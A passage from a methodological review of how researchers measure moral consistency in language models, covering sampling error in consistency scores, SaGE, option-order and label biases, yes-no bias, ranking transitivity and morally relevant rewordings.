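$$\frac{0.72}{M} - \frac{0.72}{6M} = \frac{0.60}{M} \text{ bits}$$

That is about 0.12 bits with five samples per form and 0.06 with ten. Calculating it from every possible outcome, without the approximation, gives 0.14 and 0.06.

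MoralChoice does not correct for this error. The error is too small to move a perfectly consistent model past the threshold of 0.4, so the broad classification still holds. But it affects models unequally: a model that always picks the first option gives the same answer in every sample, so its score has no such error, while a truly undecided model looks more sensitive to wording than it is. The two sets of scenarios also used different numbers of samples, which alone would make a model that split evenly on everything seem somewhat less consistent on the low-ambiguity set.

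One remedy is to shuffle a model's answers among the forms and calculate QF-C again. The inconsistency that remains is the amount to expect from sampling. Researchers with access to the model's token probabilities can instead avoid sampling altogether. Kwon and colleagues start the model's reply with "Case" and compare the scores of "1" and "2" as the next token. Together these two tokens received about 98% of the probability on average. This method is harder to use with a model that reasons at length before it answers, because its verdict depends on the reasoning it happens to produce.

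### Kappa and normalised entropy

A flip rate is also hard to compare across sets of dilemmas. If a model almost always picks the cautious option, two of its verdicts will usually agree even if they have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for agreement between two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of dilemmas on which the two forms give the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the verdicts were unrelated. Suppose a model picks the cautious option in 90% of dilemmas under each form and flips on 18%. Unrelated verdicts would also agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so kappa is 0. If another model picks the cautious option half the time under each form and also flips on 18%, the expected agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64.

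When option order is reversed, kappa can fail to distinguish random answers from a habit of always picking the first option. A model that answers at random has an expected kappa of 0. If the original order always lists the cautious option first, a model that always picks the first option gives only cautious verdicts in that order and only incautious ones in the other. Observed and expected agreement are then both 0, so kappa is again 0. If the researcher had listed the cautious option first in only half the dilemmas, the same model would get a kappa of −1. Its score therefore depends on how the researcher arranged the options.

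Normalised entropy divides the entropy of the verdicts by its maximum, $\log_2 K$ for $K$ options, so that questions with different numbers of options share a scale from 0 to 1. An even split between yes and no scores 1 if those are the only options, and 0.63 if "Ambiguous" was also an option. *TrolleyBench* (2025), a test that follows up each dilemma with clarifying and contradictory questions, also uses an entropy-based score for inconsistency.

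When researchers collect one answer per form, this entropy estimates the marginal entropy and has the same ambiguity. With six forms, three in each order, the model that always picks the first option scores exactly 1. A coin-tossing model scores 0.86 on average, because six tosses don't always split three and three.

### Comparing free-text answers with SaGE

People who ask a model for moral advice rarely give it two options to choose from, and the model often replies with a paragraph. Bonagiri and colleagues designed Semantic Graph Entropy (SaGE) for such answers. It works in five steps.

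1. A language model called Vicuna writes five paraphrases of a moral question. An automatic filter keeps those that preserve the meaning while changing the words.
2. The model under study answers each paraphrase.
3. A language model reads each question and answer and writes a "rule of thumb", a short principle that the answer seems to follow.
4. Another program turns each rule into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The rules become the points of a graph, and the distances between their vectors become its edges.
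5. A formula turns the distances into a score. Higher scores mean more consistency.

The researchers also apply the last two steps directly to the answers, without the rules of thumb. An early version of the method, in *Measuring Moral Inconsistencies*, makes the formula easiest to follow. Combined with the scaling from the later paper, it is

$$\text{SaGE} = 1 - D \cdot \frac{H(p)}{\log n}, \qquad p_i = \frac{\sum_j d_{ij}}{\sum_i \sum_j d_{ij}}$$

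where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between texts $i$ and $j$, $D$ is the average distance between two different texts, and $n$ is their number. Here $p_i$ is text $i$'s share of the total distance. It isn't the probability of an answer, so this entropy has a different meaning from the one in MoralChoice. (The later paper prints similarities in place of distances. Read literally, its formula would not give identical answers a score of 1, though the paper clearly intends higher scores to mean more consistency.)

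Suppose four of five answers are identical and the fifth is a distance of 1 from the rest. The average distance is 0.4, the scaled entropy is 0.86, and the score is 0.66. If the answers split three to two, the average distance rises to 0.6, the scaled entropy rises to 0.99, and the score falls to 0.41. Most of the drop comes from the average distance because the entropy changes little, so SaGE behaves much like an average of how dissimilar the answers are.

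### What SaGE found

The researchers took 10,000 questions from an existing collection of moral conversations with chatbots and added paraphrases, for a total of 50,000. They tested 11 models on these questions, but could afford to test GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on only a tenth of the data.

| Model | SaGE, answers | SaGE, rules of thumb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 0.243 | 0.252 |
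| OPT, 13 billion | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 0.595 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.681 | 0.478 |

Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that even the best models of the time were morally inconsistent. But a score of 0.68 is hard to interpret without knowing what a perfectly consistent model would get. In their early paper, they applied the score to the paraphrased questions themselves, which are supposed to mean the same thing, and got 0.86. Part of the gap between 0.68 and 1 therefore comes from ordinary variation in phrasing.

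The ranking of models isn't settled either. GPT-3.5 Turbo leads on answers, but Llama 2 leads on rules of thumb. The later figures also swap the two GPT models' answer scores from the early paper, which were 0.681 for GPT-4 and 0.641 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

To validate SaGE, three annotators judged whether pairs of answers to 500 selected questions meant the same thing. They agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.868, out of a maximum of 1). SaGE correlated with their judgments at 0.561 for answers and 0.592 for rules of thumb, compared with 0.522 and 0.527 for BERTScore, an existing measure of similarity in meaning. A correlation of 0.592 accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the human judgments. The early paper reported a correlation of 0.696 for rules of thumb, based on a different set of annotations.

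The most relevant experiment varied the temperature. Consistency fell as the temperature rose when the researchers asked the same question five times, but it hardly changed when they asked five paraphrases. They infer that inconsistency is intrinsic to the models and that users can't remove it with a different sampling setting. At low temperatures, repeating a question produces very similar answers, so almost all the disagreement between paraphrases must come from the paraphrasing. But the experiment can't show why the paraphrases had this effect. The model may have had no settled view, or it may have responded to words that were irrelevant to the moral question.

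In another experiment, GPT-3.5 received a human-written rule of thumb with each question and was told to keep it in mind. Its SaGE score rose from 0.438 to 0.548. Perhaps the rule settled a conflict between considerations, as the survey research would suggest. But adding the rule also put the same sentence into every prompt, and answers that echo a shared sentence will be more alike whether or not the model was undecided before.

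SaGE has a further problem as a measure of indecision, because it never identifies a verdict. Two answers that both advise the child to refuse, one because killing is wrong and the other because the law forbids it, can be far apart as vectors. SaGE would count this as inconsistency, although the verdict hasn't flipped. Some of the disagreement may also come from the rules of thumb that summarize the answers. The researchers used Vicuna to write these rules, and they acknowledge that the rules themselves may be inconsistent.

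### What the scores leave out

None of these scores shows the direction of an effect, though a researcher may be able to recover it from the underlying answers. A model that always picks the first option gets the same QF-C as one that always picks the last. Averaging over hundreds of dilemmas also hides whether a low score comes from one simple habit or from many unrelated reactions to wording. A single habit would be much easier to explain without reference to moral views.

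The scores also assume that the question forms are equivalent, even for a doubtful pair such as "asks" and "begs". *Position*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes six notions of moral consistency and argues that inconsistency can be justified under each. On this view, benchmarks should accept inconsistency when a model openly gives a recognisable moral or contextual reason for it. Such a reason could justify different answers to "asks" and "begs", but it is hard to think of one that would justify different answers when only the option order changes.

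The last difficulty is that the difference a score has to detect may be small. Take the earlier formula for lean and push, with a push of 0.5 towards whichever option comes first. A model with no lean has an inconsistency of 0.04 bits, and a model with a lean of 3 has an inconsistency of 0.01 bits. The undecided model scores higher, as the tie explanation predicts, but the difference is smaller than the error that MoralChoice's five or ten samples per form would introduce for a model near an even split.

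## How far do option order, labels and yes-or-no wording move moral verdicts?

Researchers vary one feature of a question's form at a time to see which ones change a model's answers. They have found that some models tend to choose the first option, the option with a particular letter, or "no".

### Position or letter?

The first option is usually also labelled A, so a model that changes its answer when the two option texts are swapped may be following either the position or the letter. *Unveiling the Bias Impact on Symmetric Moral Consistency of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated the two effects with three kinds of swap on the MoralChoice scenarios. The table applies these swaps to the scenario of the mother who asks for help to die.

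| Swap | What the prompt lists | Model that follows the content | Model that always picks the first line | Model that always picks "A" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | A. refuse, B. assist | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Texts | A. assist, B. refuse | Refuse | Assist | Assist |
| Letters | B. refuse, A. assist | Refuse | Refuse | Assist |
| Whole lines | B. assist, A. refuse | Refuse | Assist | Refuse |

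A model that chooses by position changes its verdict when the option texts or whole lines swap places, but not when only the letters swap. A model that chooses by letter changes its verdict when only the texts or only the letters swap, but not when whole lines swap, because each letter then stays with its text.

Zhou and colleagues tested 12 models, now all several generations old. They took each model's most probable letter or set the temperature to zero, so random sampling contributed little to the flips. These are some of the shares of high-ambiguity scenarios in which a model kept its verdict:

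| Model | Texts swapped | Letters swapped | Whole lines swapped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2B | 31.9% | 88.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 18.7% | 10.7% | 90.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.9% | 51.3% | 73.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 87.6% | 87.9% | 86.3% |

Gemma 2B's choices depended mostly on the order of the options. Llama 2 13B's choices depended mostly on the letters labelling them, and the researchers report that it tended to choose B. Mixtral kept the same verdict in about seven of eight scenarios, no matter what the researchers swapped.

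They then replaced the labels A and B with C and D. With the new labels, Llama 2 13B kept its verdict in 65.7% of the ambiguous scenarios when they swapped the option texts, up from 18.7% with A and B. Mistral 7B dropped from 61.2% to 32.5%, and Mixtral hardly changed. So neither pair of letters is neutral, and a pair that makes one model more consistent can make another less so.

For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the effect of relabelling the options depended on the set of scenarios. Averaged over the three swaps, changing the letters to C and D raised its consistency from 53.9 to 68.8% on the ambiguous set but lowered it from 78.3 to 43.0% on the clear-cut one. When the model had to repeat its preferred option instead of giving a letter, its consistency was 71.6% on the ambiguous set and 96.9% on the clear-cut one.

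### When a favourite label looks like a moral value

A preference for a label can look like a moral preference. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave language models dilemmas about a self-driving car with failed brakes, and reported that most models shared human preferences such as saving more lives. Oh and Demberg (2025) later examined the program that had generated these dilemmas, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. When a dilemma's two cases differed in the number of people saved, "Case 1" saved more people about 75% of the time. A model that always answered "Case 1" would therefore seem to value saving more lives. The same imbalance would make it seem to prefer pets to humans and men to women.

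Oh and Demberg then changed the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Llama 2 7B now chose (B) in almost all of its valid answers, and nearly all of its apparent moral preferences reversed. The researchers also generated a balanced set of 50,000 dilemmas. One model from the open OLMo family answered "Case 2" in 99% of them, and most of its apparent preferences were close to zero.

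Larger models did better. Llama 3.1 70B chose the two cases about equally often. But it still changed 20% of its verdicts when the labels became (A) and (B), and 19% when the two cases traded places. (The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so some of these flips are chance.)

Mistral 7B's results show why it helps to separate position from label. Swapping only the labels changed its answer 10% of the time, while swapping the texts changed it 78% of the time. Oh and Demberg attribute this to a preference for a label, but in Zhou and colleagues' test this pattern indicates that a model follows position.

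These biases also affect choices with no moral content. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 which of two sets of items, such as lists of countries, was more similar to a third. They varied the order, the labels, the framing of the question and whether the model had to justify its answer. Columbia Business School's *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025) gives the main figures. Across 5,447 prompts, the models chose the first option 63% of the time and "B" over "C" 74% of the time. In a simpler version with 64,800 trials, the figure for the first option was 64%. Telling the models that order didn't matter made no significant difference.

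Brucks and Toubia recommend averaging over many varied prompts. Doing so brought the rates to 50.01% for ChatGPT and 50.06% for Llama. This removes the bias from the total, but a balanced average doesn't show that the model compared the options.

### Saying "no" and doing nothing

Yes-or-no questions avoid lettered options but introduce a different bias. In the first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025), a representative sample of 285 Americans and several models responded to 22 realistic dilemmas. Some dilemmas set self-interest against the greater good, and others set costs and benefits against moral rules. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. The researchers prompted the models both to give advice and to answer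 as if they were research participants.

The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest was at stake. In the other dilemmas they showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study, with 490 participants in the preprint, found this bias again. It also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so rewording the question could change the decision even though the physical action stayed the same. People didn't show this tendency, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*.

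Omission bias and a bias toward "no" are easy to confuse because most yes-or-no dilemmas ask whether to do something, so "no" also means doing nothing. Asking about each option separately distinguishes them. Suppose the child asks "Should I help my mother die?" and then, in a fresh conversation, "Should I refuse to help her die?" A model with only an omission bias answers no and then yes, advising refusal both times, while a model with only a "no" bias answers no both times, so its advice changes from refusing to helping.

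Only the "no" bias makes a model inconsistent, since the omission bias makes it more consistent and might express a principle against intervening, as in the case of the injured deer. Researchers who use only one wording will also misjudge the omission bias. If a model endorses helping 20% of the time under the first question and 50% under the second, the average is 35%, so using the first question alone overstates its reluctance by 15 percentage points. Huang's 2026 experiment splits the yes-no bias itself into parts.

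### Is there a general bias towards "no"?

In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models share the human tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content. Five models answered questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral version offered two options, such as "valid" and "void". Other versions asked whether a clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether the model disagreed.

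In English, the models answered "no" to the plain yes-or-no question 31 to 203% more often than they chose the second option in the neutral version. All but one model also seemed to answer "no" more often when the question asked about disagreement. Braun concludes that the models lean towards "no" in English whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement, but finds no clear pattern in German or Polish.

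The published counts do not support this conclusion. Answering "no" to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is void, while answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that it is valid. If the wording had no effect, each of the 3,394 English questions would get exactly one "no" across the two wordings, for a total of 3,394. A bias towards "no" would push the total higher.

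| Model | "No" to "agree" | "No" to "disagree" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,115 | 1,390 | 2,505 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1,978 | 734 | 2,712 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 837 | 1,605 | 2,442 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2,105 | 269 | 2,374 |
| GPT-4o | 1,977 | 1,476 | 3,453 |

Only GPT-4o exceeds 3,394, and only slightly. The other four models lean towards "yes". The difference arises because Braun compares every "no" count with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version. That comparison is correct for the "agree" question, but answering "no" to the "disagree" question means choosing the first option.

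In English, all five models rejected the suggested answer more often than in the neutral version, by saying "no" to one question and "yes" to the other. Option order may explain part of this, because the suggested answer always came first in the neutral version, where a preference for the first option would have led models to choose it more often.

*Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models* tested 16 open models on factual questions and found that many had a yes-no bias, which varied greatly between models. The bias can also vary between sets of questions for the same model. GPT-4o was the exception to the "no" bias in Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas, but in the legal pairs it was the only model that leaned towards "no", and only slightly. A correction for yes-no bias therefore has to be estimated from the same model's answers to similar questions.

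### Rankings that change with the order

*Do large language models rank moral values?* has the most detailed recent evidence on order. It tests whether a model's choices could come from any ranking of seven moral principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. The models chose the worse of two violations, each described in one sentence. In one set, a woman swerves to run over a squirrel, a teenager ignores her parents' curfew, and a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

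Seven principles make 21 pairs. The researchers built six blocks of decreasing severity and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets for each model. Between January and April 2026 they tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast, all without step-by-step reasoning. They read the probabilities of "1" and "2" directly from each model, so random sampling could not cause flips.

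A ranking requires transitivity. If hitting the squirrel is worse than breaking the curfew, and breaking the curfew is worse than the bake sale, then hitting the squirrel must be worse than the bake sale. Because a model's choices are probabilities, the researchers used three versions of this requirement:

- The weak utility model requires one ranking that every choice follows at least half the time.
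- The high certainty model requires one ranking that every choice follows at least 90% of the time.
- The general random utility model allows a mixture of rankings, as if the model drew one of them at random for each answer.

The mixture is the most relevant to moral uncertainty. It describes a respondent who gives some weight to several moral rankings and answers from a different one each time. Any ranking that places $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$ also places $x$ above $z$, so the probabilities in a mixture must satisfy

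$$P(x \text{ over } y) + P(y \text{ over } z) - P(x \text{ over } z) \le 1$$

Suppose a model always judges the squirrel worse than the curfew and the curfew worse than the bake sale, but judges the squirrel worse than the bake sale only half the time. The left side of the inequality is then 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, which is above the limit of 1, so no mixture of rankings could produce these choices. With seven principles, choices can satisfy the inequality and still not come from any mixture of rankings, so the researchers checked each set of choices against mixtures of all 5,040 possible rankings.

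Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking at the 50% level and 8 did at the 90% level, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Another test found that 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. Most of the variation therefore doesn't look like the result of being torn between several coherent moral rankings. This doesn't rule out other forms of uncertainty. A strong preference for one position in the option order could also be enough to make a set fail.

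Reversing the order changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block. But this count treats small and large changes alike. In GPT-5.2's first block, the reversal only made sanctity and authority trade places, which means that one of the 21 usual choices flipped. In Llama 4's fifth block, the ranking almost turned upside down:

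| Order | Ranking from most to least wrong |
| --- | --- |
| Original | Sanctity, physical care, liberty, fairness, authority, emotional care, loyalty |
| Reversed | Loyalty, authority, emotional care, fairness, liberty, physical care, sanctity |

Only Llama 4's choice between authority and emotional care stayed the same when the options were swapped. For the other 20 pairs, the model usually picked the same number, "1" or "2", in both orders. A researcher who had tested only the original order could easily have mistaken the resulting ranking for a coherent set of moral priorities. Grok's fourth block was nearly as unstable, with 18 of 21 choices reversed.

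### What averaging hides

The researchers then averaged each model's probabilities over the six blocks and two orders. For four of the five models, the averages now fitted both a single ranking at the 50% level and a mixture. All four placed physical care first and loyalty last, as most people in an earlier study did. Gemini's average fitted a mixture, although none of its 12 individual sets did.

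The paper calls this an aggregation artifact. For DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok, the averaged ranking does not match the ranking from any individual set. The paper seems to say the same of GPT-5.2, but in its detailed results, both orders of the fourth block give the same ranking as GPT-5.2's average.

Averaging over option orders can make a habit of picking situation 1 look like complete moral uncertainty. Suppose a model always picks situation 1, and the prompts list $x$ before $y$, $y$ before $z$, and $z$ before $x$. The model's choices form a cycle, so no ranking fits them. Reversing every pair produces the opposite cycle. Averaging the two gives 50% for each pair, the same as a respondent would produce by giving equal weight to every possible ranking.

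Averaging over the two orders still shows which way the model leans if the push from position is equally strong in both. In the earlier formula, a lean of 0.5 and a push of 4 give 98.9% in one order and 2.9% in the other, for an average of 50.9%. That average is on the correct side of 50%, but it would count the same as a firm choice under a test that requires only 50%. None of the five averages passed the 90% test.

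Averaging over severity blocks is harder to justify because it combines choices about different acts. People had also rated the physical-care violations as worse than the loyalty violations in every block, so the averaged rankings may partly reflect how bad the examples were, rather than how the models rank the principles.

### Can a fixed pick express indifference?

A model that picks the first option in both orders may be indifferent between the two, with a forced choice leaving it no better way to show this. If so, position only breaks the tie, as when a person takes the nearer of two identical tins from a shelf, and the average of 50% for each option across the two orders correctly describes the model's moral view.

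The pick could instead reflect selection bias, a tendency to choose a particular position or letter regardless of how the options compare. In 2024 work that Zhou and colleagues cite, Chujie Zheng and colleagues found that models tend to choose particular option letters in multiple-choice questions.

A model's confidence doesn't show whether it is indifferent or biased, because an indifferent model that always breaks ties by position could also give the first option a probability near 100%. Zhou and colleagues measured confidence for ten open models and found that average confidence explained less than 1% of the differences in consistency among them.

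Clear-cut questions are more informative, because a model that chooses by position only when it is indifferent should stop doing so when one option is plainly worse. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a teacher who has caught a student cheating can either notify the school or assault the student. When the option texts were swapped, Mistral 7B changed its choice of action on 2% of such scenarios and 39% of the ambiguous ones, which fits the idea that position matters only when the model is indifferent. Gemma 2B changed its choice on 48% of the clear-cut scenarios, which indifference does not plausibly explain.

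When the option labels changed from A and B to C and D, the share of clear-cut scenarios on which Llama 2 7B flipped rose from 25% to 66%. Indifference between the two actions would not explain this rise, because an indifferent model should remain so whatever the labels. The letters also affected questions with correct answers. In a school-level history test, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 83.7% right with A and B in their usual order and 55.7% right with the letters swapped. Many of its errors with swapped letters clearly did not come from a lack of knowledge. Selection bias therefore explains much of the inconsistency in these older models.

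In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Gemini sometimes gave probability to words such as "Both" or "Neither", but never more than 0.074%. This is weak evidence against indifference, since the prompt asked for a number only. It would be stronger evidence if a model kept picking situation 1 when the prompt also allowed it to call the two equally wrong.

Even if a model defaults to the first option only in close cases, the cause could be moral uncertainty or incomparability rather than indifference. Adding a small advantage to the second option, as in the case of the mother, would help to separate these explanations. Increasing the advantage could also expose a strong selection bias. If the model chooses the second option only when it saves several extra lives, its preference for the first position affects more than ties.

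## Which rewordings leave the moral question unchanged?

Swapping the order of two options gives no reason to change a moral verdict. Other rewordings can add a fact, remove one or hint at something the text never states, and a model's change of verdict is warranted when it responds to a morally relevant difference. Only unwarranted changes can be evidence of indecision, so inferring indecision from inconsistency requires rewordings that alter nothing morally relevant.

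The table applies seven changes to the mother who asks her child for help to die, from the safest to the most doubtful.

| Change | One version | Other version | What else might change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym | "She has a terminal illness" | "She has a fatal illness" | Almost nothing |
| Format | Options in one sentence | Options on separate lines | Nothing |
| Trivial detail | No mention of the weather | "It is raining" | A reader may look for a reason why the text mentions rain |
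| Negation | "You should help her" | "You should not help her" | The expected answer reverses |
| Viewpoint | "My mother asks me" | "A woman asks her adult child" | Whose account it is, and who wants the verdict |
| Gains or losses | "Helping spares her two months of pain" | "Refusing leaves her in pain for two more months" | Which option seems to do the harm |
| Added context | No mention of other relatives | "Her other children beg you to refuse" | The interests at stake |

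A rough test is whether someone could cite the difference as a reason for a different verdict. Nobody could cite the rain, but the other children's wishes are a possible reason to refuse. The test is harder to apply when the rewording changes the viewpoint or describes outcomes as gains instead of losses, because the events stay the same but the description suggests a different way of looking at them.

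### Trivial edits to everyday disputes

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study covers several of these steps. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. There are five possible verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or the post gives too little information.

Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each post in 11 ways. Four models, all since superseded, then made 129,156 judgments at a temperature of 0.4. A new verdict counts as a flip if it differs from the model's most common verdict across three runs of the original post.

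Three of the rewrites were surface edits, which changed a trivial detail, added an irrelevant sentence or removed an inessential one. One added a remark about unusually warm weather to a story about a relationship. The table compares these edits with the study's other main changes.

| Model | Noise floor | Surface edits | Viewpoint edits | Explanation before verdict | Instructions moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
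| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

The researchers treat the flips after surface edits as noise because their rate, 7.5%, lies within the noise floor of 4 to 13%. But the two figures measure different things: the noise floor is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, while a flip is a single new verdict that differs from the majority verdict of three runs.

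Suppose a model gives one verdict with probability $p$ and another with probability $q = 1 - p$. The chances are then

$$P(\text{three runs disagree}) = 3pq, \qquad P(\text{a fourth differs from the majority}) = pq(1 + 4pq)$$

Since $pq$ is never more than a quarter, the second figure is between one-third and two-thirds of the first. The comparable noise floor for GPT-4.1 is therefore 1.3 to 2.6%, well below its flip rate of 7.3%. The flip rates for Claude and Qwen are also above their noise floors, while DeepSeek's flip rate of 8.2% falls within its noise floor range of 4.5 to 8.9%. If the models mostly wavered between two verdicts per post, surface edits had a small effect beyond noise on at least three of the four models.

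Some of that effect may be warranted, because not every surface edit was trivial. One edit removed the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdicts.

### Moving the instructions

Researchers can also keep the story the same and change only the protocol, which is how they ask for a verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva normally asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. In one variation they asked for the explanation first, and in another they moved the instructions to the system message, a separate part of the prompt that usually holds a developer's standing instructions.

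None of these changes adds moral evidence, yet each alternative flipped more than 22% of verdicts on 100 unedited posts. In the full sample of 1,200 original and edited posts, the structured protocols agreed on 67.6% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.55. The changes easiest to defend as morally irrelevant produced about three times as many flips as the trivial edits.

That comparison exaggerates the difference, however. For the protocol sample, the researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of the four main verdicts. In the full collection, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and these were the most stable. The protocol sample therefore has a larger share of less stable verdicts. The system-message prompt also defines the verdicts in slightly different words, so both the wording and the location of the instructions changed.

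Asking a model to explain its reasons before choosing may also change more than the format. The moral question stays the same, but the procedure for answering it changes, because the model has more text to base its verdict on. Reasoning at length made little difference to stability, though. Claude 3.7 gave the same verdict under all three structured protocols 69.2% of the time with extended reasoning and 67.8% without it. DeepSeek's reasoning model did so 61.3% of the time, compared with 58.6% for its standard model.

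In another protocol, the prompt contained the post but no instructions, and 55% of verdicts flipped. The share blaming the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and 21% of the answers gave no verdict. Only 35.7% of verdicts matched across all three alternative protocols.

Another language model sorted this free-form advice into the five verdicts. On 59 test answers, it agreed with one human reader 47.5% of the time and with another 55.9%, while the two readers agreed with each other 67.8% of the time. Some of the 55% must therefore be classification error. The classifying model was much more reliable on the simpler question of whether an answer blamed the narrator, so the large fall in that blame is harder to explain by classification error.

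### "Should" and "should not"

Adding "not" reverses a statement, so the two versions aren't paraphrases. They still make a good test because logic partly determines which pairs of answers are consistent. Anyone who agrees that a repairman should rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery must disagree that he should *not* rob it.

Katherine Elkins and Jon Chun used such pairs in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*. They tested 16 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 14 dilemmas from seven fields, including medicine and finance. They collected 30 answers per version at a temperature of 0.7, for a total of about 27,000 decisions. They counted an answer as support for the action if the model agreed with "should" or disagreed with "should not".

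| Models | Support under "should" | Support under "should not" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four small open models | 24% | 77% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 34% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 21% |

The small models agreed with 24% of the "should" statements and 23% of the "should not" statements, which suggests a simpler explanation for why they seem to reverse their moral view. They may have ignored the word "not", or they may tend to disagree with any statement.

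Elkins and Chun measure this with $p_0 + p_1 - 1$, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates of agreement with the two statements. A respondent who always accepts exactly one of the two statements scores 0. The small models scored −0.54, the US models −0.08 and the Chinese models +0.16.

Large errors on individual dilemmas can cancel out, leaving an overall score near 0. In the robbery case, the US models agreed with "should rob" 40% of the time and with "should not rob" only 2% of the time. Their score for this dilemma is −0.58, even though their overall score is close to 0.

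Two annotators read 198 responses and found only one in which the model described the action as permissible but not required, the view that would make rejecting both statements coherent. This is fairly good evidence that the models did not hold that view, though they had to agree or disagree before explaining themselves, and neither answer expressed permission without obligation.

The annotators also found that many apparent changes of view were not real. Of 102 answers counted as supporting the action, 39 did not support it, and 25 of those gave reasons against it. For example, a model might disagree with the statement that the man should not rob the store, then explain why robbery is wrong.

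When "not" is added, average support across the 16 models rises from 28% to 42% by the agree-or-disagree count. By the annotators' coding, it falls from 34% with "should" to 26% with "should not". The annotators' sample is small, so the fall could be chance, but the absence of a large rise in their coding suggests that much of the rise in the count came from models mishandling the negation.

Elkins and Chun also report the gap between a model's highest and lowest support across four versions. The two extra versions are compound sentences, one of which proposes that the repairman should not save his daughter if it means robbing the store. They change more than the word "not", so only the simple pair isolates negation. Across all four, the gap was 47 percentage points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points with it. The smaller gap would make sense if careful reading corrects some of the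 errors.

Elkins and Chun found that the gap did not shrink at temperature zero in the seven models they tested, and they infer that random sampling isn't the cause. They are right, but when two verdicts are almost equally likely, even a tiny shift in their probabilities can reverse the model's answer at temperature zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the negation has a large effect.

### Who tells the story

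van Nuenen and Sachdeva made two viewpoint edits. One told the story in the third person and called the narrator "the main person". The other kept the first person but removed all references to Reddit and ended with a question such as "Am I at fault?" The verdict flipped in 27.3% of the third-person cases and 21.3% of the first-person ones, for an average of 24.3%. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts withstood the surface edits but flipped under a viewpoint edit.

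The researchers conclude that models treat the narrative perspective as morally informative. I think their design supports a weaker conclusion, because the first-person edit doesn't change who is speaking, yet it caused almost as many flips as the third-person one.

Both edits also came with new instructions. The models chose among the forum's own labels, such as "You're the Asshole", for the original posts, but among neutral labels about who was at fault for the rewritten ones. Since changes to the instructions alone caused many flips, the new labels could explain much of the 24.3%. Changing the speaker may account for little more than the 6-point difference between the two edits.

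The third-person edit also removed other details. In one post, the narrator had been given an old gaming chair by an ex-boyfriend, referred to as "my ex" and "he". The rewritten version calls him "their partner", which leaves out his sex and makes it less clear that the relationship had ended.

Switching an account between first and third person might change the information it gives, even if nothing else changes. A first-person account of a quarrel comes from one of the people involved, who chose what to include and may have left out something embarrassing, and a reader can reasonably allow for that. A third-person account looks like a neutral summary, even if every sentence came from the same person. The narrator's decision to ask strangers for a verdict may also indicate doubt or remorse.

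But the question is who was at fault, and that depends on what happened. If both versions stipulate the same events, changing the speaker should not change the answer. Courts distrust an interested witness because the facts are uncertain, but the same facts deserve the same judgment whoever reports them.

These two positions are compatible. Viewpoint is irrelevant if the model is supposed to take the events as given, but it may matter if the model has to decide how far to trust the account. The Reddit prompts leave unclear which of these the model should do. A researcher could remove the ambiguity by telling the model in both versions that the account is accurate and complete. If the model's verdict still changed with the viewpoint, that change would be much harder to defend.

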